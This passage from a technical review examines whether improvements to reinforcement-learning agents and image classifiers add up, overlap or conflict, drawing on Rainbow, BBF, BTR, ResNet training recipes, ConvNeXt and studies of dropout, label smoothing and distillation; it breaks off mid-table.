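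They used four classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and MinAtar, a set of five miniature Atari games. These needed little enough computation that they could run each variant 100 times on the control tasks and ten times on the games. Ten runs had been too few on the control tasks because the ranges of uncertainty were too wide to support a conclusion. They tested each extension by adding it to DQN and by removing it from Rainbow, which the original study had done only in part.

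Across all nine tasks, the full combination again did best. Distributional learning, which had the largest single gain in the 2017 table, fared worse than on Atari and did not always help. Adding it to DQN lowered the score in some tasks, such as the pendulum task Acrobot and the miniature Freeway, and removing it from Rainbow raised the score in others, such as MountainCar and Seaquest.

Obando-Ceron and Castro also tested a change to DQN that isn't one of the six extensions. DQN agents normally train with the Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors. Plain squared error with Adam did much better on all nine tasks and sometimes beat the full Rainbow agent. They then compared both losses with both optimizers on the 60 full-size Atari games. Squared error with Adam clearly beat the old pairing of Huber loss and RMSprop, but the Huber loss tended to be better with RMSprop. The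 Huber loss was therefore a sensible choice for RMSprop, but it stayed in use after the optimizer changed. As a result, researchers measured the six extensions against a weaker DQN than they could have used.

### What later agents kept

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron et al., 2023) introduced BBF, an agent that builds on Rainbow and gets only about two hours of play per game. *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers et al., 2024) introduced BTR, which also builds on Rainbow and gets the full 200 million frames, but has to train on a desktop computer. Both papers report the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the runs, on a scale where 1 is human level. On 26 games, BBF scored 1.045, compared with 0.631 for SR-SPR, the agent it extends, and 0.183 for a version of Rainbow retuned for short training. On 60 games, BTR scored 7.4, compared with 1.9 for Rainbow.

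Multi-step targets have held up best, but changing the number of steps during training works better than fixing it. Looking many steps ahead speeds up learning at first but leaves larger errors at the end. BBF therefore starts with ten steps and reduces the number to three, repeating this after each of its periodic resets. The resets partly randomize the network to keep it from overfitting to early experience. The shrinking schedule did much better than a constant three steps (Rainbow's setting) or a constant ten.

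The two groups disagree about noisy layers. Schwarzer and colleagues dropped them with no significant effect on the score. With the layers, each pass through their network had taken 2.5 times as much arithmetic. Clark and colleagues kept them because the agent did worse on BattleZone in a trial without them, but found that the agent doesn't explore enough with noisy layers alone. In Double Dunk it scored 0 with only noisy layers and 23 when it also made random moves. Random moves hurt in BattleZone and Phoenix, which require precise control, so BTR uses both methods for the first half of training and then stops the random moves.

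Clark and colleagues kept the dueling network in BTR mostly for continuity with Rainbow. Removing it made no clear difference, though they tested this only on BattleZone. They also kept prioritized replay but weakened it, setting the power ω to 0.2 instead of 0.5. Earlier work had recommended 0.2 for the newer kind of distributional learning in BTR.

That newer kind, implicit quantile networks, has no fixed range of returns, which is the condition under which Hessel and colleagues expected double Q-learning to become more important. BTR doesn't test this prediction, because it also uses Munchausen learning, which averages over the possible next actions, weighted by their probability, instead of taking the maximum. Double Q-learning corrects the overestimation caused by taking the maximum, so Clark and colleagues left it out as obsolete.

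A later re-test suggests that Rainbow never contained a full version of double Q-learning. Nagarajan, White and Machado (*Deep Double Q-learning*, 2025) point out that the target network is only a delayed copy of the main one, so the two tend to overrate the same actions. In their runs on 57 games, the standard method still overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. They instead trained two sets of values on different batches, with each set choosing the actions that the other evaluates. Overestimation fell in 42 games, and the interquartile mean rose by 31 per cent.

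Reducing overestimation further didn't bring a larger gain. With two entirely separate networks, overestimation fell so far that the agent often underestimated, yet its advantage over the standard method was 23 per cent. Nagarajan and colleagues say it is still unclear how their method combines with Rainbow's other parts. The small effect that Hessel and colleagues measured in 2017 therefore applies to a partial correction, in an agent whose capped returns may already have corrected the overestimation.

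### Larger networks and what they depend on

Rainbow kept DQN's small network of three convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. Both later groups replaced it with a deeper network called Impala. For BTR, this was the most valuable addition, raising the interquartile mean by 142 per cent.

In BBF, the benefit of a larger network depended on the agent's other components. When Schwarzer and colleagues widened the layers of SR-SPR, its score peaked at one to two times the normal width and then collapsed, while BBF kept improving up to four times the width. The larger network also needed a target network, which several earlier agents for short training had left out as unnecessary. A greedy search starting from SR-SPR would therefore have rejected a very wide network.

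The same experiments contain a rare case of gains that simply add. Raising the replay ratio, the number of training updates per step of play, improves both BBF and SR-SPR. BBF stayed about 0.45 above SR-SPR at every ratio tested, so its other changes added about the same amount whether training used few updates or many. Schwarzer and colleagues had not expected the relationship to be so regular and do not explain it.

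For BTR, the published numbers are almost enough to test how the Impala network combines with the other additions. On a standard set of five games, the full agent scores 7.7 and Rainbow with only Impala added scores 6.3. The 142 per cent figure implies about 3.2 for BTR without Impala. The score for plain Rainbow under the same conditions is missing, but Clark and colleagues list two published results for those games. The original agent scores 3.6, and a public software library's reduced version, which lacks double Q-learning, dueling and noisy layers, scores 1.3. If plain Rainbow scores 3.6, the interaction is +1.8 and the changes help each other, but if it scores 1.3, the interaction is −0.5 and they overlap.

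Some of BTR's parts make the agent more practical to train without raising its score. Playing 64 copies of a game in parallel lowers the score slightly, but training takes 328 per cent longer without it. A pooling layer that condenses the network's output also lowers the score somewhat, but it removes 77 per cent of the parameters. These two parts allow the agent to finish training in under 12 hours on a desktop computer.

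### Prioritized replay in robot control

*Beyond Isolation* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extended the question from Atari games to simulated robots, whose movements vary continuously instead of coming from a short list. The baseline was soft actor-critic, which trains one network to choose movements and another to estimate their value. The study combined three additions on 18 tasks with eight seeds each: a more stable network design called SimBa, extra training in predicting rewards and future states, and a form of prioritized replay.

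SimBa helped in every combination Zhao and colleagues tried. Prediction training alone made the baseline worse, especially on walking and running tasks, but combining it with SimBa worked better than using either alone. They then improved how the predictions feed into the rest of the agent. When they also added prioritized replay, one of the two most important parts of Rainbow, the score fell.

They suspected that early in training, while the agent's estimates are still poor, large errors don't reliably show which steps to prioritize. They therefore drew steps uniformly at first and introduced the priorities gradually. On six of the tasks, this delay lowered the score of the plain baseline with prioritized replay from 0.250 to 0.165, but raised the full system's score from 0.671 to 0.713. The uncertainty ranges overlap in both comparisons, so the results are at most weak evidence that the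 effect reverses. The complete agent, with both adjustments, scored 17.6 per cent higher than one that combined the same three additions without them.

Zhao and colleagues kept all settings fixed, whereas Hessel and colleagues retuned Rainbow's learning rate and changed how it calculated replay priorities. Some of the conflict could therefore come from settings that suited the baseline but not the combination.

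## Improvements that overlap: recipes for image classification

Recipes for training image classifiers often contain several changes with the same purpose, usually to prevent overfitting. Their gains are therefore more likely to overlap than those of Rainbow's extensions, which were chosen to fix separate faults.

He et al. (2018) combined about a dozen small changes, which they called tricks. Together, the tricks raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.87 per cent, the study's own baseline, to 79.29 per cent, a gain of 3.42 points. The study's headline gain is 3.99 points because it is measured from an earlier published score of 75.3 per cent.

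| Changes, in the order added | Accuracy (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.87 | |
| Large batches, 16-bit numbers and related changes | 76.21 | 0.34 |
| Three changes to the network (ResNet-50-D) | 77.16 | 0.95 |
| Cosine decay | 77.91 | 0.75 |
| Label smoothing | 78.31 | 0.40 |
| Mixup | 79.15 | 0.84 |
| Distillation | 79.29 | 0.14 |

The large batches and 16-bit numbers mainly save time, cutting an epoch from 13.3 minutes to 4.4. Raising the batch size from 256 to 1,024 lowered accuracy by 0.70 points, even with a proportionally higher learning rate. He and colleagues tried three changes to recover the loss. Warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first few epochs, gained 0.76 points with the large batch but only 0.16 with the small one. Initializing each block of layers to pass its input through unchanged gained 0.44 points with the large batch and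 0.16 with the small one. Exempting biases (constants that a layer adds to its output) from weight decay lowered accuracy by 0.34 points with the large batch and 0.03 with the small one, but they kept it in the recipe.

The changes to the network also brought modest gains. Moving the halving step to a neighbouring layer added 0.45 points, replacing the wide first filter with three smaller ones added 0.21, and a similar fix to a shortcut path that discarded three-quarters of its input added 0.29. The resulting network, ResNet-50-D, does about 13 per cent more arithmetic than ResNet-50 but trains only 3 per cent more slowly.

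### How the four refinements work

Cosine decay keeps the learning rate high for longer than the old schedule of tenfold cuts.

Label smoothing puts a limit on confidence. A classifier gives each class a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the target for the correct class is 100 per cent, the network can always lower its loss by raising that class's score further. With *K* classes and a target of 1 − ε, the loss is lowest when the correct score exceeds the others by

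$$\log\frac{(K-1)(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

For ImageNet's 1,000 classes and an ε of 0.1, the best gap is about 9.1. Tong He and colleagues measured the gaps in a network trained with label smoothing and found that they clustered around this value, with fewer extremes than in a network trained without it.

In distillation, a small network (the student) learns from both the correct labels and the probabilities that a larger, trained network (the teacher) gives for the same image. For a photograph of a husky, the teacher might give some probability to other sled dogs and almost none to teapots, which gives the student more information than the label alone. Tong He and colleagues used a 152-layer ResNet as the teacher. They divided both networks' raw scores by a "temperature" of 20 before converting them to probabilities, which evens out the probabilities so that unlikely classes count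 for more.

Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, $x_i$ and $x_j$:

$$\hat{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j$$

Mixup blends two images and blends their labels in the same proportion. An image that is 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent dog gets a target of 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent dog. The program draws the proportion, λ, at random for each pair, mostly near 0 or 1, so one image usually dominates.

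Label smoothing, distillation and mixup all replace a single certain answer with probabilities spread over several classes, which is a reason to expect their benefits to overlap.

### Distillation and mixup together

Tong He and colleagues trained three networks with neither distillation nor mixup, with each alone, and with both. Every run also used cosine decay and label smoothing. Two of the networks were Inception-V3, another large classifier, and MobileNet, a small one for phones.

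| Network | Neither (%) | Distillation (%) | Mixup (%) | Both (%) | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50-D | 78.31 | 78.67 | 79.15 | 79.29 | −0.22 |
| Inception-V3 | 78.40 | 78.26 | 78.77 | 78.34 | −0.29 |
| MobileNet | 72.93 | 71.97 | 73.28 | 72.51 | +0.19 |

On ResNet-50-D, distillation gained 0.36 points and mixup 0.84, which sum to 1.20. Together they gained 0.98, an overlap of 0.22 points. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, trained ResNet-50 with 100 seeds, and the accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.10 points. If the 2018 runs varied as much, an overlap calculated from four of them has a standard deviation of 0.20 points, so chance alone could easily produce an overlap of 0.22.

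The comparison also has two confounds. He and colleagues trained for 200 epochs with mixup and 120 without it, because blended images take longer to learn from. Part of mixup's gain may therefore come from the extra training. When they combined mixup with distillation, they also trained the teacher with mixup. The drop in distillation's gain from 0.36 to 0.14 points may therefore be partly due to the longer training and the different teacher.

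Distillation lowered the accuracy of the other networks, Inception-V3 and MobileNet. MobileNet lost 0.96 percentage points without mixup and 0.77 with it. He and colleagues suspect that a ResNet teacher suits only ResNet students, because networks from different families distribute their predicted probabilities differently.

Tong He and colleagues then used the ResNet-50-D networks as starting points for two other tasks. In object detection, where a program draws boxes around objects, the score rose with every refinement, from 78.30 to 81.33. Distillation added 0.25 points, mixup added 0.39, and the two together added 0.62, so their gains were almost additive. In segmentation, where a program labels every pixel, cosine decay raised pixel accuracy to 79.25 per cent, but label smoothing lowered it to 78.64 and mixup lowered it further, to 78.47. They suggest that training on soft labels may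 blur fine detail. A recipe tuned on ImageNet can therefore include changes that reduce accuracy on other tasks.

### A longer stack

Lee, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Compounding the Performance Improvements of Assembled Techniques in a Convolutional Neural Network*, built on the 2018 recipe and reached 82.78 per cent accuracy. Their headline starting point of 76.3 per cent comes from a run with the old learning-rate schedule, but they added the techniques to a baseline of 76.87 per cent.

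| Change | Accuracy (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.87 | |
| ResNet-50-D | 77.37 | 0.50 |
| Label smoothing | 78.35 | 0.98 |
| Mixup, with 200 epochs instead of 120 | 79.10 | 0.75 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 79.71 | 0.61 |
| DropBlock, with 270 epochs | 80.40 | 0.69 |
| Selective kernels in place of squeeze-and-excitation | 81.40 | 1.00 |
| Distillation | 81.69 | 0.29 |
| 600 epochs | 82.10 | 0.41 |
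| Branches at two resolutions, with larger test images | 82.44 | 0.34 |
| Anti-aliasing | 82.69 | 0.25 |
| AutoAugment | 82.78 | 0.09 |

Squeeze-and-excitation and selective kernels adjust the strength of a layer's channels, which detect different patterns, to suit each image. DropBlock blanks out random regions of the network's internal signals, and anti-aliasing blurs the signals slightly before the network shrinks them. AutoAugment distorts the training images using rules that a search program found.

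The first six steps gained 0.76 points on average and the last five gained 0.28. Training took five times as many epochs as the baseline, and the finished network is slower, processing 312 images a second compared with the baseline's 536.

Later gains may be smaller because the changes overlap or because weaker changes happened to come last. Separate tests of the two channel methods give clearer evidence of interference. Squeeze-and-excitation alone gained 1.10 points and selective kernels alone gained 1.62, but the two together gained only 1.20. Adding squeeze-and-excitation to a network that already has selective kernels therefore loses 0.42 points. By contrast, selective kernels gained 1.46 points when Lee and colleagues added them to ResNet-50-D, almost as much as on the ordinary network. ResNet-50-D changes how the network shrinks the image, not how it handles channels.

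Label smoothing shows how much a gain can depend on the baseline. It raised accuracy by 0.98 points for Lee and colleagues but by 0.40 for He and colleagues, although both groups used ResNet-50-D, cosine decay and 120 epochs. The two groups reached nearly the same accuracy with label smoothing (78.35 and 78.31) and again with mixup (79.10 and 79.15). Lee and colleagues reported the larger gain because their network started 0.54 points lower.

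AutoAugment is more useful than its gain of 0.09 points would imply. When Lee and colleagues tested the networks on images damaged by noise, blur and similar faults, it brought the second-largest improvement in the stack, after mixup.

They also argue that changes to the network and measures against overfitting reinforce each other. The evidence from ResNets is weak. A package of label smoothing, mixup, DropBlock and distillation added 3.17 points to a heavily modified ResNet-50, compared with 2.91 to an ordinary ResNet-101 and 3.45 to an ordinary ResNet-152. If the modifications made the package more effective, the modified network should have gained clearly more than both. On MobileNet, squeeze-and-excitation added 1.69 points without such a package and 2.05 with one, which does suggest that the two help each other.

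The MobileNet runs also cast doubt on He and colleagues' explanation for the failure of distillation. Lee and colleagues used a teacher from yet another family, EfficientNet, and raised MobileNet's accuracy from 73.54 to 74.18 per cent. They chose a temperature of 1, whereas the 2018 study used 20, so the earlier failure may have come from the settings.

### Better training for the same network

Wightman and colleagues improved only the training of ResNet-50. The standard version in the software library PyTorch scored 76.1 per cent. Their recipes reached 78.1 per cent in 100 epochs, 79.8 in 300 and 80.4 in 600. The recipes include mixup, random distortions of the images, and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another. The longer ones add stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training.

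They switched single parts of each recipe on and off, but published no stepwise table. Each figure is the number of points gained or lost by including that part.

| Part | 100 epochs | 300 epochs | 600 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.16 |
| Stochastic depth | −0.49 | +0.06 | +0.44 |

Stochastic depth hurt the 100-epoch run and helped the 600-epoch run. These are the only results clearly larger than the noise, since differences between two single runs have a standard deviation of about 0.14 points. Label smoothing brought no reliable gain at any length, although it had gained 0.40 points in the 2018 recipe. Overlap is a plausible reason, because Mixup and CutMix already soften the labels in the newer recipes.

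Wightman and colleagues also changed the loss. The usual loss treats a blend of a cat and a dog as partly one and partly the other, while theirs treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision and counts the blend as both. Their published runs include training with and without this change, each with and without repeated augmentation, which puts several distorted copies of the same image in one batch. At three settings of the learning rate and weight decay, the interaction was +0.10, −0.09 and −0.46 points. A researcher who tried only one of these settings could have reported either additive gains or substantial overlap.

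The advantage of better network designs shrank under the new recipes. ResNet-50-D had beaten ResNet-50 by 0.95 points in the 2018 study. Its lead fell to 0.6 points with the 100-epoch recipe, 0.4 with the 300-epoch one and 0.3 with the 600-epoch one. Squeeze-and-excitation had added about 0.6 points in published scores, but with the 600-epoch recipe the network that used it scored 0.4 points lower than plain ResNet-50.

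Some of this shrinkage comes from tuning, because Wightman and colleagues tuned the recipes for plain ResNet-50 and applied them to the other networks unchanged. When they compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, an image transformer of about the same size, ResNet-50 led by 79.9 to 79.6 per cent with the recipe tuned for ResNet-50 but trailed by 79.2 to 80.4 with one tuned for DeiT-S. Better designs and better training may therefore overlap less than the table of leads suggests, because nobody retuned the training for each design.

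### Rebuilding the network in steps

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, instead adopted a modern training recipe first and kept it fixed while they changed ResNet-50 step by step into a new network, ConvNeXt, borrowing design choices from the image transformer Swin. Accuracy rose from 76.13 to 81.97 per cent, averaged over three seeds. The recipe alone, which included training for 300 epochs instead of 90, accounted for 2.69 of the 5.84 points gained.

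Several of the design changes Liu and colleagues made lowered accuracy until they added the next one. Using filters that each look at a single channel nearly halved the arithmetic but lowered accuracy by 1.23 points. They used the saved computation to widen the network, which raised accuracy by 2.22 points. Moving these filters earlier in each block lowered accuracy by 0.72 points but made larger filters practical, which recovered 0.65 points. Greedy search would have rejected the first change in each pair. Liu and colleagues persisted because the complete design had already worked in Swin.

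The last four changes gained 0.65, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.50 points, so the gains did not shrink steadily. The final change, using separate layers to shrink the image, made training break down until Liu and colleagues added normalization layers, which keep the signals at a steady size, around each point where the image shrinks.

### How much a ceiling explains

One way to allow for the 100 per cent ceiling on accuracy is to measure the share of remaining errors that each change removes. In the 2018 study, distillation removed 1.7 per cent of ResNet-50-D's errors and mixup removed 3.9 per cent. If each had removed the same share when the two were combined, accuracy would have reached 79.50 per cent, compared with 79.51 from adding their percentage-point gains. The ceiling therefore explains about 0.01 points of the 0.22-point overlap.

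Wightman and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50-D to 80.7 per cent with their longest recipe, so if the network itself limits accuracy, that limit is above 79.29 per cent.

The ceiling on accuracy explains more of the decline in gains in Lee and colleagues' longer stack, but still not all of it. On average, each of the first six steps removed 3.6 per cent of the remaining errors, and each of the last five removed 1.5 per cent. The two groups would be equally effective by this measure if the highest possible accuracy were about 83.7 per cent. The same additions took the larger ResNet-152 to 84.19 per cent, so higher accuracy is possible on these data, although a network the size of ResNet-50 could have a limit near 83.7 per cent. The ordinary 100 per cent ceiling would be enough to explain the smaller gain from one late change, anti-aliasing. It added 0.37 points alone and 0.25 near the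 end of the stack, removing about 1.5 per cent of the errors in both cases.

ConvNeXt's design changes raised accuracy by 3.15 percentage points on ResNet-50 and by 2.46 on ResNet-200, which started out more accurate and so had fewer errors to remove. The changes cut errors by 14.9 and 13.0 per cent respectively. Measuring the gains this way removes nearly half of the relative difference between them.

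Gains can also be small when accuracy is far below its maximum. In the 2018 study, cosine decay, label smoothing and mixup together raised ResNet-50-D's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.99 points. On Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, they raised it by only 0.36 points, from 56.34 to 56.70 per cent.

### Recent tests

Newer work supports the view that label smoothing overlaps with varied image distortions. In *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier with TrivialAugment, which applies a randomly chosen distortion to each image. Adding ordinary label smoothing raised accuracy by 0.04 to 0.10 percentage points on three image collections, well within the variation across five runs. Accuracy on one collection was only about 65 per cent, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain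 the small gain there.

Siedel and colleagues also tested an adaptive version that softens a label more when the distortion is stronger. It helped when they used a single type of distortion, but as they added more types, it stopped helping and then made results worse.

The choice of baseline therefore matters when testing new proposals. *MaxSup* (2025) proposes a replacement for label smoothing and tests it on ImageNet without mixup or CutMix, to keep the training objective unchanged. This isolates the method but doesn't show whether it would improve a recipe that already includes mixup and CutMix.

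Stepwise tables remain common. *VCMamba* (2025), which combines convolutional layers with a newer type of layer for processing sequences, lists successive gains of 0.5, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 points. Such a table can't show whether the later gains are smaller because the improvements overlap or because the weaker ones were added last.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran a more informative test in *ViT-5*, which updates the vision transformer, a network that processes patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens. Their smallest version has fewer parameters than ResNet-50 and scores 82.2 per cent, 1.8 points more than ResNet-50 reached with Wightman and colleagues' longest recipe. They tested the network with neither, either or both of two popular changes, LayerScale and SwiGLU. LayerScale multiplies each block's output by learned factors that start out very small, and SwiGLU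 uses some of a layer's signals to control how much of the others gets through.

| Changes | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 83.86 |
| SwiGLU | 83.94 |
| LayerScale | 84.16 |
| Both | 83.70 |

The interaction between LayerScale and SwiGLU is −0.54 points, and using both does worse than the baseline. The four combinations ranked the same way in a larger model that generates images, so the result is less likely to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues think that both changes weaken some of the network's channels and that together they turn off too many. They therefore kept LayerScale and left out SwiGLU.

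Wang and colleagues made another change work by adapting it. Registers are extra learned tokens that the network can use to hold working information. Added in their usual form, they lowered the mid-sized model's accuracy from 84.02 to 83.90 per cent, because they clashed with the way the new network encodes position. Accuracy rose to 84.16 per cent after the team gave the registers their own position code.

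## Improvements that conflict or need retuning

When two training improvements conflict, the methods may be incompatible, or the combination may only need different hyperparameters because the current ones suit the baseline.

A conflict that survives retuning is a true conflict, and one that disappears is only apparent. Let *f*(*S*, *h*) be the score of a recipe with changes *S* and hyperparameters *h*. The best score those changes can reach is

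$$F(S) = \max_h f(S, h)$$

A and B truly conflict if *F*(AB) is below the better of *F*(A) and *F*(B). The conflict is only apparent if the combined recipe does worse than one of the changes alone at the old settings, but not when each recipe uses its own best settings.

### Too much regularization

Too much regularization stops a network from learning patterns that would help with new images. Suppose a classifier is most accurate with 5 units of regularization, and its accuracy falls below that maximum by 0.1 points times the square of its distance from 5 units. The baseline has 2 units, so its shortfall is 0.9 points. Method A alone adds 2 units and cuts the shortfall to 0.1 points. Method B alone adds 3 units and cuts it to zero. With both methods, the network has 7 units and a shortfall of 0.4 points, which is worse than with either method alone. Removing the baseline's 2 units brings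 the total back to 5 and the shortfall to zero.

Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem when they improved a 200-layer ResNet on ImageNet in *Revisiting ResNets*. They report each accuracy as an average of two runs.

| Change, in the order added | Gain (points) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 79.0 |
| Cosine decay | +0.3 | 79.3 |
| 350 epochs instead of 90 | −0.5 | 78.8 |
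| Running average of the parameters | +0.3 | 79.1 |
| Label smoothing | +1.3 | 80.4 |
| Stochastic depth | +0.2 | 80.6 |
| RandAugment (random image distortions) | +0.4 | 81.0 |
| Dropout | −0.3 | 80.7 |
| Lower weight decay | +1.5 | 82.2 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | +0.7 | 82.9 |
| ResNet-D (the changes behind ResNet-50-D) | +0.5 | 83.4 |

Training methods alone raised accuracy from 79.0 to 82.2 per cent, and the two architecture changes raised it to 83.4. Two of the steps, longer training and dropout, lowered accuracy when first added, so a greedy search, which keeps only changes that help immediately, would have rejected both. Longer training caused overfitting until the regularizers were in place. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen signals in the network to zero during training, reduced accuracy until Bello and colleagues lowered the weight decay.

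A second experiment tested two strengths of weight decay with different sets of regularizers. It used separate held-out images, so its scores are not comparable with those above.

| Network | Other regularizers | Accuracy at weight decay 0.0001 (%) | Accuracy at 0.00004 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| ResNet-50 | RandAugment, label smoothing | 82.4 | 82.3 |
| ResNet-50 | The same plus dropout | 82.2 | 82.7 |
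| ResNet-200 | None | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| ResNet-200 | RandAugment, label smoothing | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| ResNet-200 | The same plus dropout and stochastic depth | 85.3 | 85.5 |

Adding dropout to ResNet-50 lowers accuracy by 0.2 points with the stronger weight decay but raises it by 0.4 with the weaker one. The best score with dropout is 0.3 points higher than the best without it, so the conflict disappears once weight decay is retuned. In the networks trained without other regularizers, weaker weight decay lowers accuracy by 1.0 and 0.8 points, so the old, stronger setting suited the baseline and needed to change only when other regularizers were added.

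The toy example treats every unit of regularization as equally good, so after retuning, A and B together do no better than B alone. The gain of 0.3 points also shows that this is too simple, since dropout evidently helps ResNet-50 in a way that weight decay does not.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Reducing weight decay improved ResNet-200 by 1.5 points in the stepwise table but by only 0.2 in the second experiment. The two results come from different test images, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

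### Dropout before batch normalization

Dropout can also conflict with batch normalization. *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2018) attributes the conflict to the way each method's behavior changes between training and testing.

During training, dropout keeps each signal with probability *p* and divides those it keeps by *p*, so that the average stays the same. During testing, it keeps every signal without rescaling. Batch normalization divides signals by their spread in the current batch during training. During testing, it divides them by a running average of that spread, stored during training.

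Dropout can conflict with a batch normalization layer that follows it, because dropout changes the signal's variance in training but not in testing. For example, a signal that is equally often −1 and 1 has a variance of 1. In training, dropout with *p* = 0.5 sets half the values to 0 and doubles the rest, which raises the variance to 2, and batch normalization stores that variance. In testing, dropout is off and the variance is 1 again, but batch normalization still divides by the square root of 2. The signals come out at about 0.71 of their intended size, and later layers can amplify the error because their stored values also come from training.

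For a signal with mean *c* and variance *v*, the ratio of the test variance to the training variance is

$$\frac{v}{\frac{1}{p}(c^2+v)-c^2}$$

This equals 1 only if *p* is 1, which means no dropout at all.

Li and colleagues tested four network designs on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They placed dropout directly before the last batch normalization layer of each block and dropped half the signals. To check the explanation, they passed the training images through the trained networks with dropout off and measured the averages and spreads again, without changing any other parameter. The figures are average error rates over five seeds.

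| Network | No dropout (%) | Dropout (%) | Dropout, values measured again (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet | 23.73 | 32.45 | 26.57 |
| DenseNet | 22.58 | 31.45 | 26.98 |
| ResNeXt | 17.78 | 19.04 | 18.24 |
| Wide ResNet | 19.17 | 21.08 | 20.70 |

The correction recovered half to two-thirds of the loss in the first three networks and a fifth in Wide ResNet. Since it changed only the stored values, the mismatch must have caused that part of the loss. Dropping half the signals in every block may be too much regularization for the smaller networks, which would explain some of the remaining loss.

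The paper that introduced batch normalization suggested that it makes dropout unnecessary because both regularize the network. That overlap would explain why dropout adds little, but not why the error rate rose by nearly nine points.

Wide layers somewhat reduce the conflict between dropout and batch normalization. When a convolutional layer sits between the two, each of its outputs sums many signals, and in a wide layer the signals that dropout randomly removes matter less relative to the variation that the signals share. On CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, dropout in this position lowered Wide ResNet's error from 3.97 to 3.81 per cent.

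According to the formula, the conflict in the original arrangement is real, because no learning rate or weight decay removes the mismatch. Moving dropout after the last batch normalization layer does. Dropping a fifth of the signals there lowered the ImageNet error of three large networks by about 0.2 points each. Bello and colleagues already had dropout in this position, so the conflict they found between dropout and weight decay has a different cause.

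### Label smoothing and distillation

Distillation relies on the differences between the probabilities a teacher gives the wrong classes, but label smoothing trains a network to make those probabilities equal. A teacher trained with label smoothing may therefore be more accurate but provide less information for training a student network.

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that a more accurate teacher produced a less accurate student on handwritten digits. A teacher trained with dropout had an error rate of 0.67 per cent, and its student had 0.74. A teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower error rate, 0.59 per cent, but its student had 0.91. The teachers differed in both dropout and label smoothing, so this comparison alone can't separate their effects. They also distilled a ResNet into a smaller network on CIFAR-10. Students of teachers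 trained with label smoothing did no better, and sometimes did worse, than students trained on smoothed labels without a teacher.

Plots of the activations in the layer before the output showed what teacher networks trained with label smoothing had lost. Without smoothing, images of one class formed a broad cloud, with some closer to one wrong class and some to another. With smoothing, they formed a tight cluster roughly equally distant from all the other classes.

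Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) disputed the conclusion in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*. They argued that the lost information mostly concerns classes that are easy to distinguish, while smoothing moves similar classes, such as toy and miniature poodles, farther apart. On ImageNet, smoothing a ResNet-50 teacher raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 student from 71.43 to 71.82 per cent and that of a ResNet-50 student from 76.33 to 77.05, averaged over three runs. The gains were larger on a collection of bird photographs, but the teacher's accuracy also rose there by 1.6 points.

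Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, tried to reconcile the two results through the distillation temperature. A higher temperature evens out the teacher's probabilities, which gives more weight to similar classes. This pulls the student's clusters for those classes together, undoing the separation that smoothing created. The table gives the students' ImageNet accuracy, averaged over three runs.

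| Student | Temperature | Teacher without smoothing (%) | Teacher with smoothing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 71.55 | 71.62 |
| ResNet-18 | 2 | 71.35 | 68.43 |
| ResNet-18 | 3 | 69.57 | 66.57 |
| ResNet-18 | 64 | 66.23 | 65.47 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 76.50 | 77.04 |
| ResNet-50 | 2 | 76.20 | 76.10 |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 75.39 | 75.82 |
| ResNet-50 | 64 | 74.29 | 74.63 |

At a temperature of 2, smoothing the teacher lowers the ResNet-18 student's score by 2.9 points. With the best temperature for each teacher, smoothing raises the score by 0.07 points for that student and 0.53 for the ResNet-50 student. On the bird photographs, the same comparison gives gains of 0.14 and 0.84 points for the two ResNets and a loss of 0.16 for MobileNet. In these experiments, the large conflict therefore disappears when the temperature is tuned for each teacher.

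Temperature doesn't explain all of the disagreement. The ResNet-50 student did better with a smoothed teacher even at temperatures of 3 and 64, where Chandrasegaran and colleagues expected a conflict. Müller and colleagues found a conflict on CIFAR-10 even though they had set the temperature to 1 for their smoothed teachers, which is supposed to be safe. Their result may depend on the small data set or the choice of networks.

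### A learning rate that no longer fits

Some changes shift the best learning rate. In the parabolic example from the beginning, training diverges at rates above one third. A change that doubles the curvature of the loss halves that limit to one sixth, so a rate of 0.2, which worked before, would now make training diverge.

A milder shift in the best learning rate can make two good changes look incompatible. Suppose a language model reaches a loss of 3.00 nats at its best learning rate, and changes A and B each lower the best achievable loss by 0.02 nats and halve the best rate. Suppose also that a rate twice too high raises the loss by 0.01 nats and a rate four times too high raises it by 0.04, because the increase grows with the square of the number of doublings. If the effects of A and B add up, each change alone gives a loss of 2.99 at the original rate, but both together give 3.00, the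 same as with neither. Retuning the rate for the combination would give 2.96.

| Recipe | Loss at the baseline's rate (nats) | Loss at the recipe's best rate (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| A | 2.99 | 2.98 |
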